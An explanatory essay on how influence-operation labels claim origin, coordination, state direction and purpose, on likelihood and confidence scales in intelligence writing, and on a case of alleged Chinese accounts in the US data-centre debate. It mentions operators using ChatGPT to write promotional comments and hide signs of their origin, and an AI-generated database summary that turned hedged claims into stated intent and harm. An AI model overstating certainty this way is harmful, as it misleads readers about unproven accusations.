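# Attributing origin and purpose when AI systems label influence operations

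## What a label of "influence operation" claims

An influence operation is a coordinated, usually covert effort to change what an audience believes or does, for the benefit of whoever runs it. The people who run its accounts are called operators, and they may work for themselves, a paying client or a government. Attribution means finding out who is responsible for an operation and, sometimes, why they run it. The public sees the result as a label, such as a notice on a social media account or a line in a company's report.

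OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a campaign centred on the website of an "International Burke Institute", supposedly an expert body in Israel. The site published an index of national sovereignty that was flattering to Russia. OpenAI checked 36 of the site's articles and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet, some credited to the wrong author. Operators who wrote their prompts in Russian had ChatGPT produce comments promoting the site on X, LinkedIn and other networks, and told it to hide any linguistic sign of where they came from. Few people saw the posts. OpenAI judged that the accounts "very likely" originated in Russia. It also found traces of a handful of real people in Israel who may have represented the institute, but could not determine how they were connected with the operators.

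These labels became routine after the US presidential election of 2016, when the Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg company that employed people to run fake accounts, used Facebook to reach American voters. *Attributing Information Influence Operations* (Pamment and Smith, 2022), a study for two research centres with ties to NATO and the EU, reports that the three largest platforms had announced more than 350 "takedowns", or removals of whole networks, by mid-2022. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, keeps a running count, and its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) lists networks from 81 countries, most often Russia (53 networks), Iran (41) and China (14).

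Several everyday terms overlap with "influence operation", and people often use them as if they meant the same thing.

- A **bot** is an account that software runs.
- A **troll** is an account that a person runs, often alongside others, to disrupt or deceive.
- **Disinformation** is false or misleading content that someone spreads in order to deceive.
- **Coordinated inauthentic behaviour** is Meta's term for networks of accounts and pages that work together to mislead people using false identities.
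- **Foreign information manipulation and interference** (FIMI) is the EU's term for manipulative, intentional and coordinated behaviour, mostly legal, by foreign states or other actors, that can harm a society's values and political processes.

An influence operation does not need bots or disinformation. One Russian-run network that Meta removed in 2026 repeatedly boosted authentic news articles because they suited its aims.

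### Who publishes labels, and what they can see

Intelligence services have the deepest access because they can intercept communications and recruit human sources, but they usually publish the least. To protect those methods, they tend to release only a conclusion. Pamment and Smith cite the Mueller report on Russian interference in the 2016 election as the exception, though censors blacked out 46% of its part on influence operations. Official assessments sometimes become public in other ways. EDMO's *The greatest threat to European information integrity is coming from the U.S* (2026) opens with an internal EU assessment that Reuters made public in November 2026. It described a covert Russian network that had tried to exploit riots in France.

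Social media platforms hold the records that outsiders most want. DiResta (2026), in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, lists IP addresses (the network addresses from which devices connect), login patterns, device information and connections among accounts. DiResta spent years at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which analysed takedowns, and is defending that work against political attack, but the description of who could see which records does not depend on that dispute. Each platform has these records only for its own service, so it has to rely on others to find out whether the same operators also run a website and a Telegram channel.

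AI companies are the newest to label influence operations, and they see a different stage of the work. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, explains that the company may catch an operation while operators are still planning it and writing the material, but can't see it once it is live. The operators described in OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) asked ChatGPT to polish their work reports, which set out their objectives and their plans for evading detection on Facebook. A platform would not normally see such reports. But an AI company sees only what passes through its own models, and OpenAI's models had not produced the articles on the Burke Institute's site.

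Research groups and journalists work mainly from open sources, such as public posts, website registrations and company records, and they can follow an operation from one platform to the next. Their findings can be less independent than they appear. Pamment and Smith reviewed 59 published reports and found that 19 made their own attribution, 26 cited somebody else's, ten added their own evidence to an outside attribution and four made none. Researchers often started from a platform's attribution and tried to confirm it without seeing the technical data behind it. Three reports that name the same culprit may therefore all rest on one platform's private records.

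Commercial monitors sell the same kind of judgement to companies and governments. Two Six Technologies trains machine-learning models to identify what it calls unattributed malign influence accounts on X, and advertises "high confidence" in the results. Vendors have a commercial interest in finding influence operations. Pamment and Smith note cases in which private intelligence firms took write-ups of their findings to journalists to establish themselves in the market.

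### From odd activity to a published label

An investigation usually starts with something that looks wrong. On 11 September 2025, Anthropic's investigators noticed news websites publishing almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of one another. Other cases begin with a tip, as when All Eyes on Wagner, a group that tracks Russian mercenaries, alerted the company to an operation in the Central African Republic.

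Investigators next decide which accounts belong together. The news sites shared hosting behind a single deployment, and someone had registered their domains from France within ten weeks. That let the investigators tie about 70 sites to one operator account, along with 70 matching accounts on X and more than 250 that existed to comment. This step matters because any conclusion about the group applies to every account in it. Investigators sometimes decline to make a link. When OpenAI found an account in one Chinese-origin cluster posting images that accounts from another operation had already shared, it called the overlap "insufficient to conclusively establish a connection".

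Anthropic attributed the websites to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency. It suspected that the work was for customers with a stake in the Congo conflict but could not confirm who they were, and it found no evidence that any government directed it. An organization's lawyers and managers may also influence a conclusion like this before it is published. Pamment and Smith describe platforms considering retaliation by regulators and access to markets, and publishers choosing their wording to limit legal liability.

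The published label can be very short. A typical entry in Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026) gives the number of YouTube channels removed, the language of the content and whom it favoured or criticised. Some entries also name a country to which the campaign is "linked", but many do not.

Software does much of this, and detection is the most automated step. Meta's systems block most advertisements from Doppelganger, a long-running Russian campaign, before anyone sees them, and Meta uses both automated and manual detection to catch removed networks that try to come back. Software also does some crude attribution. In November 2025 X launched "About this Account", which shows where an account is based, and users soon noticed popular accounts supporting Donald Trump that appeared to be outside the United States. Fortune (2025) reported that within hours X had withdrawn some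 of the information and its head of product had conceded that the data were "not 100%".

Language models now write labels too, and they can make a judgement stronger without any new evidence. In August 2026 X announced that it had found a bot farm of about 200,000 accounts. Crowdfund Insider's *China Bots Identified as Fomenting Dissent in the US on X* quotes X as describing "suspected Chinese" accounts, 200 of which were "posting in a manner that could manipulate a legitimate debate" about AI and energy. The OECD's *Chinese AI-Driven Bot Farm Manipulates US AI Policy Debate on X* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, includes an AI-generated summary stating that the campaign "aimed to influence American discourse". The entry carries a warning not to treat its contents as the OECD's official view. X had described a possible effect of the posts, but the summary attributed an intent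 to the campaign, and the entry's headline dropped the word "suspected".

### Four claims in one label

The case shows how much a short label can hold. Four separate claims may be packed into it:

- **Origin**: the place or group from which the operators work.
- **Coordination**: the accounts act together by arrangement and are not merely alike.
- **State direction**: a government encourages, supports, coordinates or orders the activity, to whatever degree.
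- **Purpose**: the effect that the operator or sponsor wants to bring about.

Suppose twenty accounts post, week after week, that a planned container port will raise taxes in a coastal town. All twenty profiles list the town as home, but the platform's records place them in one city abroad. A newspaper calls them a foreign state's operation to stop the port.

The label may be right about origin but wrong about coordination. The account holders could be twenty emigrants who moved to that city for work, still read the town's paper, have parents who pay tax there, and are acting independently.

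A marketing firm in the city might instead run all twenty accounts from one office, using a script. The accounts would then be coordinated, but the client would be a rival port company and no government would be involved.

If the client were the foreign government, the newspaper would be right about state direction but could still be wrong about purpose. The contract might ask only for accounts with a large local following, to use in some later dispute, and the firm's staff might have picked the port because angry residents share posts about it. In that case, the government would not care whether the port is built.

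Coordination and purpose can also be present without foreign involvement. Twenty residents who agree in a group chat to post against the port every evening are coordinated and have the purpose the newspaper named, but no foreigner is involved. What they are doing is usually called campaigning.

The invented cases resemble real ones. The French agency's network rewrote the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences, which fits an aim of earning money much better than an aim of winning an argument. One of the work reports that OpenAI found advised starting Facebook accounts with lifestyle content and believable daily-life personas, so early posts from such accounts would reveal almost nothing about their purpose. DiResta recalls that technical signals could make Twitter (now X) confident that a network operated from China, but did not always establish who ran it, whether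 the Chinese government directed it or what it was trying to accomplish.

Published labels differ widely in how many of the four claims they make. The table sets out four from 2026.

| Label | Origin | Coordination | State direction | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: 31 YouTube channels praising Iran and criticising the US | "Linked to" the United Kingdom | Yes | No claim | No claim beyond the slant of the content |
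| Anthropic: about 70 fake news sites | French advertising agency | Yes | No evidence found | Commercial; customers unconfirmed |
| OpenAI: posts against US data centres | "Likely" China | Yes, probably one team at a private company | Probably work for provincial government clients | To influence US audiences, among others |
| Meta: network aimed at Armenia's election | ANO Dialog, a Russian organisation | Yes | Organisation is "state-linked"; founded by Moscow's city government | To boost the party "Strong Armenia" |

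Google's entry is the easiest to misread. A reader who sees content favourable to Iran under the heading "influence operations" will probably assume that Iran sponsored it, although Google named only the United Kingdom.

Publishers define their terms differently. In 2018 Twitter used "information operation" only for manipulation that it could reliably attribute to a government or an actor linked to one, according to *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior*, a survey by Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues (2026). Meta's policy on coordinated inauthentic behaviour is based on false identities and applies to foreign and domestic networks alike, whatever they post, so a takedown under that policy does not necessarily imply that a government was involved. Anthropic's definition includes an intent to deceive or covertly influence. A publisher that uses a label may therefore be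 making a claim that another publisher using the same label has never examined. Readers also cannot tell from the label alone how probable each claim is or how good the evidence for it is.

### Who pays for a mistake

A wrong label first harms the people behind the accounts. *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations* (Sunil, 2026) reports on suspensions that X announced shortly before the US midterm elections. X named Iran, China and Russia but did not disclose how many accounts it had tied to each. If 1% of the suspensions were mistaken (a hypothetical rate, since no real one is public), 130 ordinary users would have lost their accounts during an election campaign, under suspicion of serving a foreign power.

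Correct labels can hurt bystanders too. After X's announcement about data centres, a man whose material the suspected Chinese accounts had promoted denied any relationship with them in The Free Beacon's *Chinese Fake Accounts Push Anti-Data Center Drive*. Pamment and Smith describe a protest group that Facebook removed in 2018 because an adversary had created it, after hundreds of genuine people had signed up to demonstrate. Loose use of the label casts suspicion on whole political movements. In October 2026 a rumour circulated that strikes on the data centres of Yandex, a Russian internet company, had silenced "Russian bots" among supporters of Germany's AfD, Reform UK and Donald Trump. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* found no notable drop in activity.

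A missed operation harms the audience it deceives, and sometimes specific people its operators target. The operator in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real individuals as militants so that the security forces would act against them. The model refused. Another operation, selling election manipulation in Malaysia, fabricated dossiers against an opposition politician. According to the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS, 2026), foreign manipulation targeted more than a hundred individuals and close to 200 organisations in a single year.

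Many missed operations would have done their audiences very little harm. Before the 2022 US midterms, Twitter removed six networks it had linked to China and Iran. DiResta's former group and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab examined the networks' 705,864 tweets and found that 592,333, about 84%, had no likes.

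## Likelihood and confidence

Weighing the harm of a wrong label against the harm of a missed operation requires some idea of how likely the label is to be wrong. Intelligence analysts distinguish between likelihood, which is how probable it is that a judgement is true, and confidence, which is how good the evidence and reasoning behind it are.

Suppose two investigators examine the twenty accounts that oppose the container port, and each puts the chance that a foreign government paid for them at 70%. One has seen the marketing firm's books, which show payments from a company that works mostly, though not only, for that government. The other has a single anonymous email from someone claiming to be a former employee. The likelihood is the same, but the investigator with the email should have much less confidence in it. A second email could move that investigator's estimate down to 20% or up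 to 95%, but would barely change the other investigator's estimate.

### Putting probability into words

US intelligence analysts must follow *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies. When they describe a likelihood in words, they must choose from seven pairs of terms, each with a range of percentages. The British equivalent, the Probability Yardstick, appears in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

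| Directive 203 | Range | UK yardstick | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | About 55–75% |
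| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to just under 100% |

The American and British lists are similar but not interchangeable. An American analyst would call a 40% chance "unlikely", while a British one would call it a "realistic possibility". The British list also has gaps between its bands and no term for an exactly even chance. The UK government prefers words to bare percentages because few intelligence judgements come from quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look too precise. If OpenAI used "very likely" in the American sense when it placed the Burke Institute accounts in Russia, it allowed a 5% to 20% chance that they were somewhere else.

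ODNI also forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A reader of "we have high confidence that the accounts are likely Russian" may not know whether "high" or "likely" gives the odds. An analyst might instead write: "The accounts are likely run from Russia. We have moderate confidence in this judgement, because the login records could reflect a proxy server." ODNI also requires analysts to name the causes of their uncertainty, such as old or scarce information, and explain how these affect the judgement, as the second sentence of the example does. Where it helps, they should add what new evidence would change their minds.

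Analysts must assess plausible alternative explanations, especially when the uncertainty is large. In practice, alternatives often get little room. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, cite the 2002 US intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons, which opened with 42 paragraphs supporting its main judgement and confined the doubts about a nuclear programme to a two-paragraph box.

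An analyst who wants a good record of correct calls has a reason to leave out alternatives. Suppose she thinks it 60% likely that a government directed a network and 40% likely that it did not. If she gets one point for naming the right answer, "the government did it" scores 0.6 on average. If she states both probabilities and her score is the probability she gave to the true answer, she averages 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, so mentioning the alternative lowers her average score.

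### How readers hear the words

The lists go back to a misunderstanding that Sherman Kent, a senior CIA estimator, described in *Words of Estimative Probability* in 1964. In March 1951, he and his colleagues told the government that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility", and a State Department official asked him what odds they had in mind. Kent meant about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but the official had assumed something much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

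Kent proposed five bands, centred on 7% ("almost certainly not"), 30% ("probably not"), 50% ("chances about even"), 75% ("probable") and 93% ("almost certain"). He reserved "possible" for things whose odds nobody could estimate, and allowed no adjective in front of it. The British term "realistic possibility" breaks that rule, but it has a defined probability range. Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", thought that a writer could convey only a general sense of the odds. Kent disagreed, but conceded that many readers probably shared their view.

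Research suggests that people interpret expressions of likelihood differently. For *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, published in the CIA's journal in 1964, Wark surveyed users of such terms and found general agreement about "probable" but much disagreement about other expressions. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) had volunteers read sentences from the UN climate panel's reports. The volunteers' interpretations differed from the panel's definitions even when they had those definitions in front of them, and varied with their attitudes to climate change. The same may well happen with labels on influence operations, since their readers include people who already blame Moscow for online quarrels and people who think the whole subject is a hoax.

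Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested Directive 203's terms on 924 people. Without guidance, readers' interpretations matched the directive 32% of the time on average. A link to the full table or a pop-up note helped little. Printing the probability range in brackets after the word raised the match to 66%. Any publisher of labels could adopt this format immediately, though about a third of readings would still not match.

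### What confidence means

Microsoft's *An attribution model for influence operations* (2023) contains three definitions that the company's analysts took from a US intelligence estimate on Iran.

- High confidence generally means high-quality information, or a question that allows a solid judgement. The judgement can still be wrong.
- Moderate confidence means credibly sourced and plausible information that is not good enough, or well enough corroborated, for a higher rating.
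- Low confidence means questionable or implausible information, evidence too fragmentary to support solid deductions, or serious concerns about the sources.

None of these includes a probability. A low-confidence judgement may well be true, but the analysts have little information to support it. People can also agree on a judgement but differ in their confidence. In 2017 the CIA and FBI had high confidence that Russia's president had wanted to help Donald Trump win, while the National Security Agency had moderate confidence. British analysts use the same three levels and choose between them based on their information, the rigour of their analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They also state in writing what remains uncertain and, where appropriate, how to reduce that uncertainty, which tells a reader far more than a label such as "moderate".

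American analysts have used confidence levels inconsistently. Researchers at the National Intelligence University traced the history in a 2019 paper that ODNI released in 2024. After the intelligence failure on Iraq, Congress required agencies to express uncertainty or confidence properly. The first version of Directive 203, in 2007, required analysts to state a confidence level but did not define the term. Every agency looked first at the quality of the sources, and some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. "Moderate" seems to have become the default. Senior readers complained about sentences that mixed confidence with likelihood, so the 2015 version banned them, but the confusion continued.

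Likelihood and confidence are different quantities, but an analyst cannot set them independently. Weak sources lower confidence and should also keep the likelihood estimate away from the extremes. The university's researchers give the example of an analyst who writes that one country "almost certainly" will invade another tomorrow and then admits to low confidence. They call this nonsensical because poor evidence cannot justify "almost certainly".

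Marchio (2014), in *If the Weatherman Can*, describes how the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence arm, tried giving readers both likelihood and confidence ratings. The title comes from a director of the agency who wondered why analysts could not give percentages as weather forecasters did. In January 1976 the agency began adding percentages for probability, and the letters A, B and C for confidence in the source material, to selected reports. It then surveyed 750 readers, of whom 128 replied. Most liked the percentages and said they increased their confidence in the information. Few liked the letters, which the agency dropped that July. It kept the percentages until at least August 1977, and probably for some years after.

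The trial faded as its champions left office. Some analysts had feared that numbers would make a hunch look like a measurement. One analyst who took part also blamed poor training and the agency's failure to track how often its judgements proved right. Without that record, nobody can tell whether judgements rated 70% likely prove right about 70% of the time. The 128 readers were few and perhaps unusually keen, but their answers are a little worrying. Percentages made them trust the reports more, whether or not the analysis was any better, and they could do without the letters that described the evidence.

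### One scale from 0 to 100

Investigators of influence operations have recently moved in the opposite direction, towards a single number. *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026), a joint report from a NATO-accredited research centre and a Ukrainian government centre, sets several scales side by side in one table. These are three of its columns.

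| Number | Source rating ("Admiralty" scale) | Probability words | Microsoft's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | Unreliable / cannot be judged | Almost certainly not true | Very low |
| 20–39 | Doubtful / possibly unreliable | Unlikely / improbable | Low |
| 40–59 | Fairly reliable / possibly true | Even chance | Moderate |
| 60–79 | Reliable / probably true | Likely / probable | High |
| 80–100 | Completely reliable / confirmed | Very likely / almost certain | Very high |

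The lowest band, 0–19, is the most misleading because it gives the same score to someone who cannot judge a claim and someone who is nearly sure it is false. An investigator with no idea whether a government is behind a network would seem to have almost ruled it out. The table also cannot express strong evidence against a claim. If the port investigator's documents show that a government almost certainly did not pay for the accounts, the likelihood of state direction is perhaps 3% and the confidence in that judgement is high. The table would label this "very low confidence", which reads as a weak accusation when the finding should clear the government.

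The Microsoft column is also wrong, because it shows five levels and Microsoft defines only three. A few lines above the table, Smith and colleagues describe the company's model as having three. Microsoft attaches no numbers to its levels.

The source column merges two ratings that intelligence officers have long kept apart. In the older code that Kent mentions, "C-3" combines a letter for the source with a number for the content of the report. Keirstead (2016), in *MISP Taxonomies*, was replying to an objection to such merging from Dave Cridland, another engineer working on STIX, a data format for exchanging information about online threats. Cridland contrasted a plausible report from an unreliable source, which an investigator should try to corroborate, with an unlikely report from a reliable source, whom the investigator might ask for more detail. A single score would not show which of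 these to do, and nobody could recover the original ratings from it. In the same exchange, John Wunder imagined one program marking a report "high" and another displaying it with the Admiralty scale's top grade, which means that other sources have confirmed it, even though they might not have.

The engineers went ahead with a shared scale because tools from different makers used different scales and could not exchange ratings automatically. A range of 0 to 100 could hold all of them. Patrick Maroney pointed out in another message that software could then add up scores, average them, and give more weight to sources with a good record. Smith and colleagues argue that a shared scale would also help governments, platforms and researchers compare their findings and defend them before a regulator or a court.

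These are good arguments for a common scale of likelihood or a common scale of confidence, but not for a scale that mixes the two, because averaging a 70 that means "reliable source" with a 70 that means "probably true" gives a meaningless number. Conversion also blurs the bands. *STIX v2.1* (2025), the current version of the format from the standards body OASIS, includes a table presented as following Directive 203, but the table counts a 42% chance as "roughly even", while the directive counts it as "unlikely". OASIS gives no number to a report whose truth nobody can judge, a safeguard that the NATO table lost.

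Smith and colleagues combined likelihood and confidence in a single rating when they examined a campaign of messages about corruption in Ukraine. They judged that Russia had at least shaped, and perhaps coordinated, the work of the people running it, and rated their confidence "high (>80% likelihood)". They acknowledged that they had no payment records, contracts or internal documents, but argued that their other evidence made up for the gap. That may be true, but the kinds of evidence they describe as independent overlap. Analysts had picked out the incidents as pro-Kremlin partly because the messages matched Kremlin narratives, so finding that the messages mirrored Russian state messaging should have added little to the case. If likelihood and confidence had been stated separately, readers could have accepted the likelihood estimate and still seen that the evidence for Russian direction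 was mostly indirect.

### Several claims, one probability

A label that makes several claims is true only if all of them are, so their probabilities need to be multiplied. Kent noted in a footnote that if probability words were multiplied in the same way, and "we believe" and "likely" each meant 75%, then "we believe it likely" would mean only about 56%. He thought this ridiculous, since a writer who adds "we believe" is only being modest.

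Take a label which says that accounts are run from a certain country, that its government directs them, and that they aim to swing an election. Suppose that the chance of the origin being right is 0.9. If it is right, the chance that the government directs the accounts is 0.6. If that is right too, the chance that the purpose is the election is 0.7. The chain rule of probability gives

P(whole label) = P(origin) × P(direction, given origin) × P(purpose, given origin and direction) = 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 ≈ 0.38.

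In the language of Directive 203, one "very likely" and two "likely" claims have produced an "unlikely" label. The possible outcomes divide up like this:

| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong country | 1 − 0.9 | 0.10 |
| Right country, no state direction | 0.9 × 0.4 | 0.36 |
| Right country, state direction, other purpose | 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.3 | 0.16 |
| Whole label right | 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 | 0.38 |

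The complete label is narrowly the best single guess, but it is wrong in some respect 62 times out of 100. A publisher that sincerely believes it has chosen the best explanation may still be more likely than not to mislead.

Each probability after the first is conditional on the earlier ones, so including it does not always lower the total much. If login records lead to an office inside a defence ministry, direction is close to certain once the origin is right, and the product hardly falls. Multiplying three stand-alone probabilities as if they were independent would give too low an answer in that case.

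Nobody knows such probabilities to one decimal place, and words are even less precise. If the three claims are rated "very likely" (80–95%), "likely" (55–80%) and "likely" (55–80%), the whole label could have a probability anywhere from about 24% to about 61%. A single "high confidence" rating for all three claims usually describes the best-supported one, often the origin. Smith and colleagues recommend that every major claim carry its own confidence range, the kinds of evidence it rests on and a note of the gaps, which is a better approach than their table.

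### A hedge lost in retelling

A careful hedge also works only if people keep it when they repeat the claim. On 19 October 2020, two weeks before the US presidential election, 51 former intelligence officials published a letter about emails that the New York Post had obtained from a laptop said to belong to Hunter Biden, son of the Democratic candidate. They wrote that the emails' emergence had "all the classic earmarks of a Russian information operation", but that they did not know whether the emails were genuine and had no evidence of Russian involvement, only experience that made them "deeply suspicious". They made their claim about purpose conditional, writing that if they were right, Russia was trying to influence how Americans voted.

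Politico first reported the letter under the headline "Hunter Biden story is Russian disinfo, dozens of former intel officials say". The headline presented the signatories' suspicion as a finding, and the word "disinfo" added a claim that the material was false, which they had expressly left open. Three days later, Joe Biden said in a televised debate that some 50 former national security officials had called the accusations against him a Russian plan.

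James Clapper, a former director of national intelligence who had signed the letter, told the Washington Post in 2023 that Politico had deliberately distorted it. He said the signatories had only raised "a yellow flag" and that the caveat was clear in the fifth paragraph. They had also noted that Russia's methods included releasing accurate material, so proving the emails genuine would not by itself have settled who was spreading them. Experts working for the Post authenticated thousands of the emails, and prosecutors used the laptop as evidence against Hunter Biden in 2024. No public evidence of a Russian role has emerged.

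Clapper's defence is a fair answer to the headline but works less well for the letter. "All the classic earmarks" is memorable, and "deeply suspicious" is not on any scale of likelihood. The signatories did not weigh the obvious alternative, that the owner of a Delaware repair shop had come by the laptop in the way he described. Michael Morell, the former acting CIA director who organised the letter, told Congress in 2023 that he had also wanted to help Biden in the debate. Directive 203 did not bind the signatories, since they had left government. Had they followed it anyway, they would have had to use a term tied to a numerical probability, such as "roughly even chance", which would have been harder for a headline writer to turn into a statement of fact.

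## Origin of accounts and origin of a narrative

The former officials who signed the 2020 letter separated the question of whether the emails were genuine from the question of who was spreading them. People arguing publicly about influence operations often miss a similar distinction, between where a set of accounts comes from and where the opinion those accounts repeat comes from. "Origin" means something slightly different for an account, a network and a narrative.

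- The origin of an **account** is the place or group from which its operator works. Login records, device settings and the operator's working language all bear on it. The home town in the profile is weak evidence, because the operator chose it.
- The origin of a **network** is the group that runs its accounts. If a firm in one country works for a client in another, a publisher has to specify which of them it means.
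- The origin of a **narrative** is whoever first told it. Investigators look for dated earlier tellings, such as newspaper articles or complaints to a regulator. Often there is no single first teller, because many people noticed the same thing on their own.

Suppose that in March a resident of the port town reads the council's budget, concludes that the port will raise taxes and writes to the local paper. In May the twenty accounts begin to repeat the claim. The platform's login records could prove that all twenty operators work abroad, but they would contain nothing about the letter, which is in the paper's public archive. The records also would not explain why thousands of townspeople believe the claim by June. Some read the letter, some read the budget, and a few may have seen the accounts.

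### A Chinese campaign in an American argument

AI companies depend on data centres, which use large amounts of electricity and water, and many Americans do not want one nearby. In August 2025 a poll by the climate news site Heatmap found registered voters evenly divided over having one nearby. By May 2026 its polling found 71% opposed and 21% in favour. Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, cites both polls and describes a growing belief that the backlash "can't be entirely homegrown".

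Kevin O'Leary, a television personality and the lead investor in a planned 40,000-acre data centre site in Utah, said he had "irrefutable" evidence for that belief. After local officials approved the project in May 2026, he announced that his staff had examined IP addresses and found "two cells inside of Utah" acting for the Chinese government. He named a non-profit, Alliance for a Better Utah, and a political consultancy, Elevate Strategies, and both denied it. WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm*, an NPR report, says the non-profit's tax documents showed revenue of around $200,000 in 2024, similar to other recent years. *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* (Richards, 2026) reports that O'Leary later said he had "no evidence" and now faces a defamation suit. His method could not have worked anyway, because an IP address can suggest roughly where a device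 is, and an address in Utah suggests that its user is in Utah.

OpenAI had better evidence for its judgment that the accounts behind the "Data Center Bandwagon" campaign "likely originated in China". It reported in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) that the operators wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, and hid their location with VPNs because OpenAI does not allow access from China. They posed as Americans from a variety of backgrounds.

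Evidence in the same report suggests that the narrative came from the United States. The operators used a regional newspaper's reporting to have ChatGPT make comic strips about a capacity auction, in which a power grid operator pays generators in advance to be available when demand peaks. Their accounts posted the results on X beside links to ordinary news stories. The Chinese operators were repeating an argument about electricity bills that had already appeared in the American press. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* quotes Ben Nimmo, OpenAI's principal investigator, as saying, "The debate existed already." OpenAI called the subject a "legitimate debate" and found "no evidence of meaningful breakout" beyond the campaign's own activity.

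X's announcement followed in late August and used the hedges "suspected" and "could manipulate". The 200 accounts that posted about AI and energy made up 0.1% of the bot farm. X did not say what the other 199,800 had posted about, and it did not name any accounts or operators.

X's announcement was probably not a second, independent discovery, though it looks like one. TechSpot's *X says China used hundreds of bot accounts to amplify fears* (2026) points out that at least two of X's example images had already appeared in OpenAI's June report. OpenAI had also listed #capacityauction, a rather obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots.

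Darren Linvill, who co-directs the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University, checked X's claim by searching for that hashtag in a Clemson archive of data from suspended X accounts. He found 90 posts, all from January. Stan (2026), in *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience*, reports that each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it, and that at least 59 accounts had no engagement. Linvill called the episode a "non-story" and said that no real humans had seen the posts.

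That last remark goes a little further than his data. People can read a post without liking or answering it, and a search for one hashtag would miss any of the 200 accounts that never used it. Linvill also thinks X probably suspended the accounts before they could gather a following, which would partly explain their failure. The dates support his remark better. Every post he found dated from January, and a University of Pennsylvania survey found opposition to local data centres 12 points higher in early August than in February and March.

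### How the hedges fared

The survey figures appear in Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026). The headline states as fact what X had only suspected, but the text is more careful, reporting that the accounts "tried to influence" Americans and that organic opposition is "very real".

Politicians and investors dropped more of the qualifications. Jared Moskowitz, a Democratic congressman, wrote that China and other adversaries were running psychological operations to divide Americans and that "it has been working". Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, replied "true". Shaun Maguire, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, went furthest in the replies that The Free Beacon collected, writing that "the negative sentiment started with China". His claim was about the origin of the narrative. X's statement contained nothing about that, and OpenAI's report contained evidence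 against his claim.

The AI-generated explanation in the OECD database classes the event as harmful because the farm "is actively posting and influencing narratives", which it treats as harm that is "realized, not just potential". Nobody had shown any influence, and the posts Linvill found were seven months old. The entry also describes the accounts as spreading misinformation, although X had not called the posts false. Bloomberg had reported electricity price rises of up to 267% in areas near data centres, which supported the accounts' main complaint.

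Some pro-AI groups had reached the same conclusion from much weaker evidence. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) reports that they collected posts from foreign accounts as signs of a backlash driven by China and its proxies. One account, based in Africa, described failing water pressure near a data centre in Georgia, which the New York Times had covered. Another, in Poland, repeated a prediction by the head of the American investment firm BlackRock. The groups admitted that they could not say precisely how many such posts came from China or its proxies. Even if they had the locations right, the accounts seem to belong to foreigners who had read American news and formed an opinion.

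The Facebook pages "Indiana Life", which has 44,000 followers, and "Kansas Life" deserve more suspicion because people in Bangladesh run them under local names. But Dina Sadek, an analyst at the research company Graphika, says in WIRED's *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers* that such pages may exist only "for monetization purposes". 404 Media's *AI grifters are making anti data center slop with AI* counts hundreds of similar pages, which adapt the same kind of picture to each state, and suggests that spam accounts are a good "barometer" of American political concerns. Someone who earns money from attention will copy whatever already makes people angry, so the popularity of a foreign page run for money is a sign that the narrative was popular before the page took it up.

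In *All Politics Are Local, Until There's a Foreign Megaphone* (2026), Alethea, a company that sells analysis of online threats, reports coordinated campaigns from Russia, China and, to a lesser extent, Iran, on top of what it calls "genuine local opposition". Sadek, by contrast, said in June that domestic actors were leading the conversation and that Graphika, with two exceptions, had not yet seen organised campaigns traceable to a foreign actor. The companies disagree partly because they counted different things. Alethea included articles in foreign state media, and Richards found that nearly all of Alethea's examples translated, reposted or reframed the work of American journalists and researchers. Pro-Russian accounts, for instance, had apparently reposted thermal images of data centres that the US broadcaster PBS first aired.

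Alethea did not dispute that description. It replied that foreign actors often do not fabricate falsehoods, probably because they have realised "they do not need to". It also told Richards that its analysis "does not attempt to measure impact", but in that analysis it warns of "stalled permits" if the activity continues, which a reader could easily mistake for a measurement.

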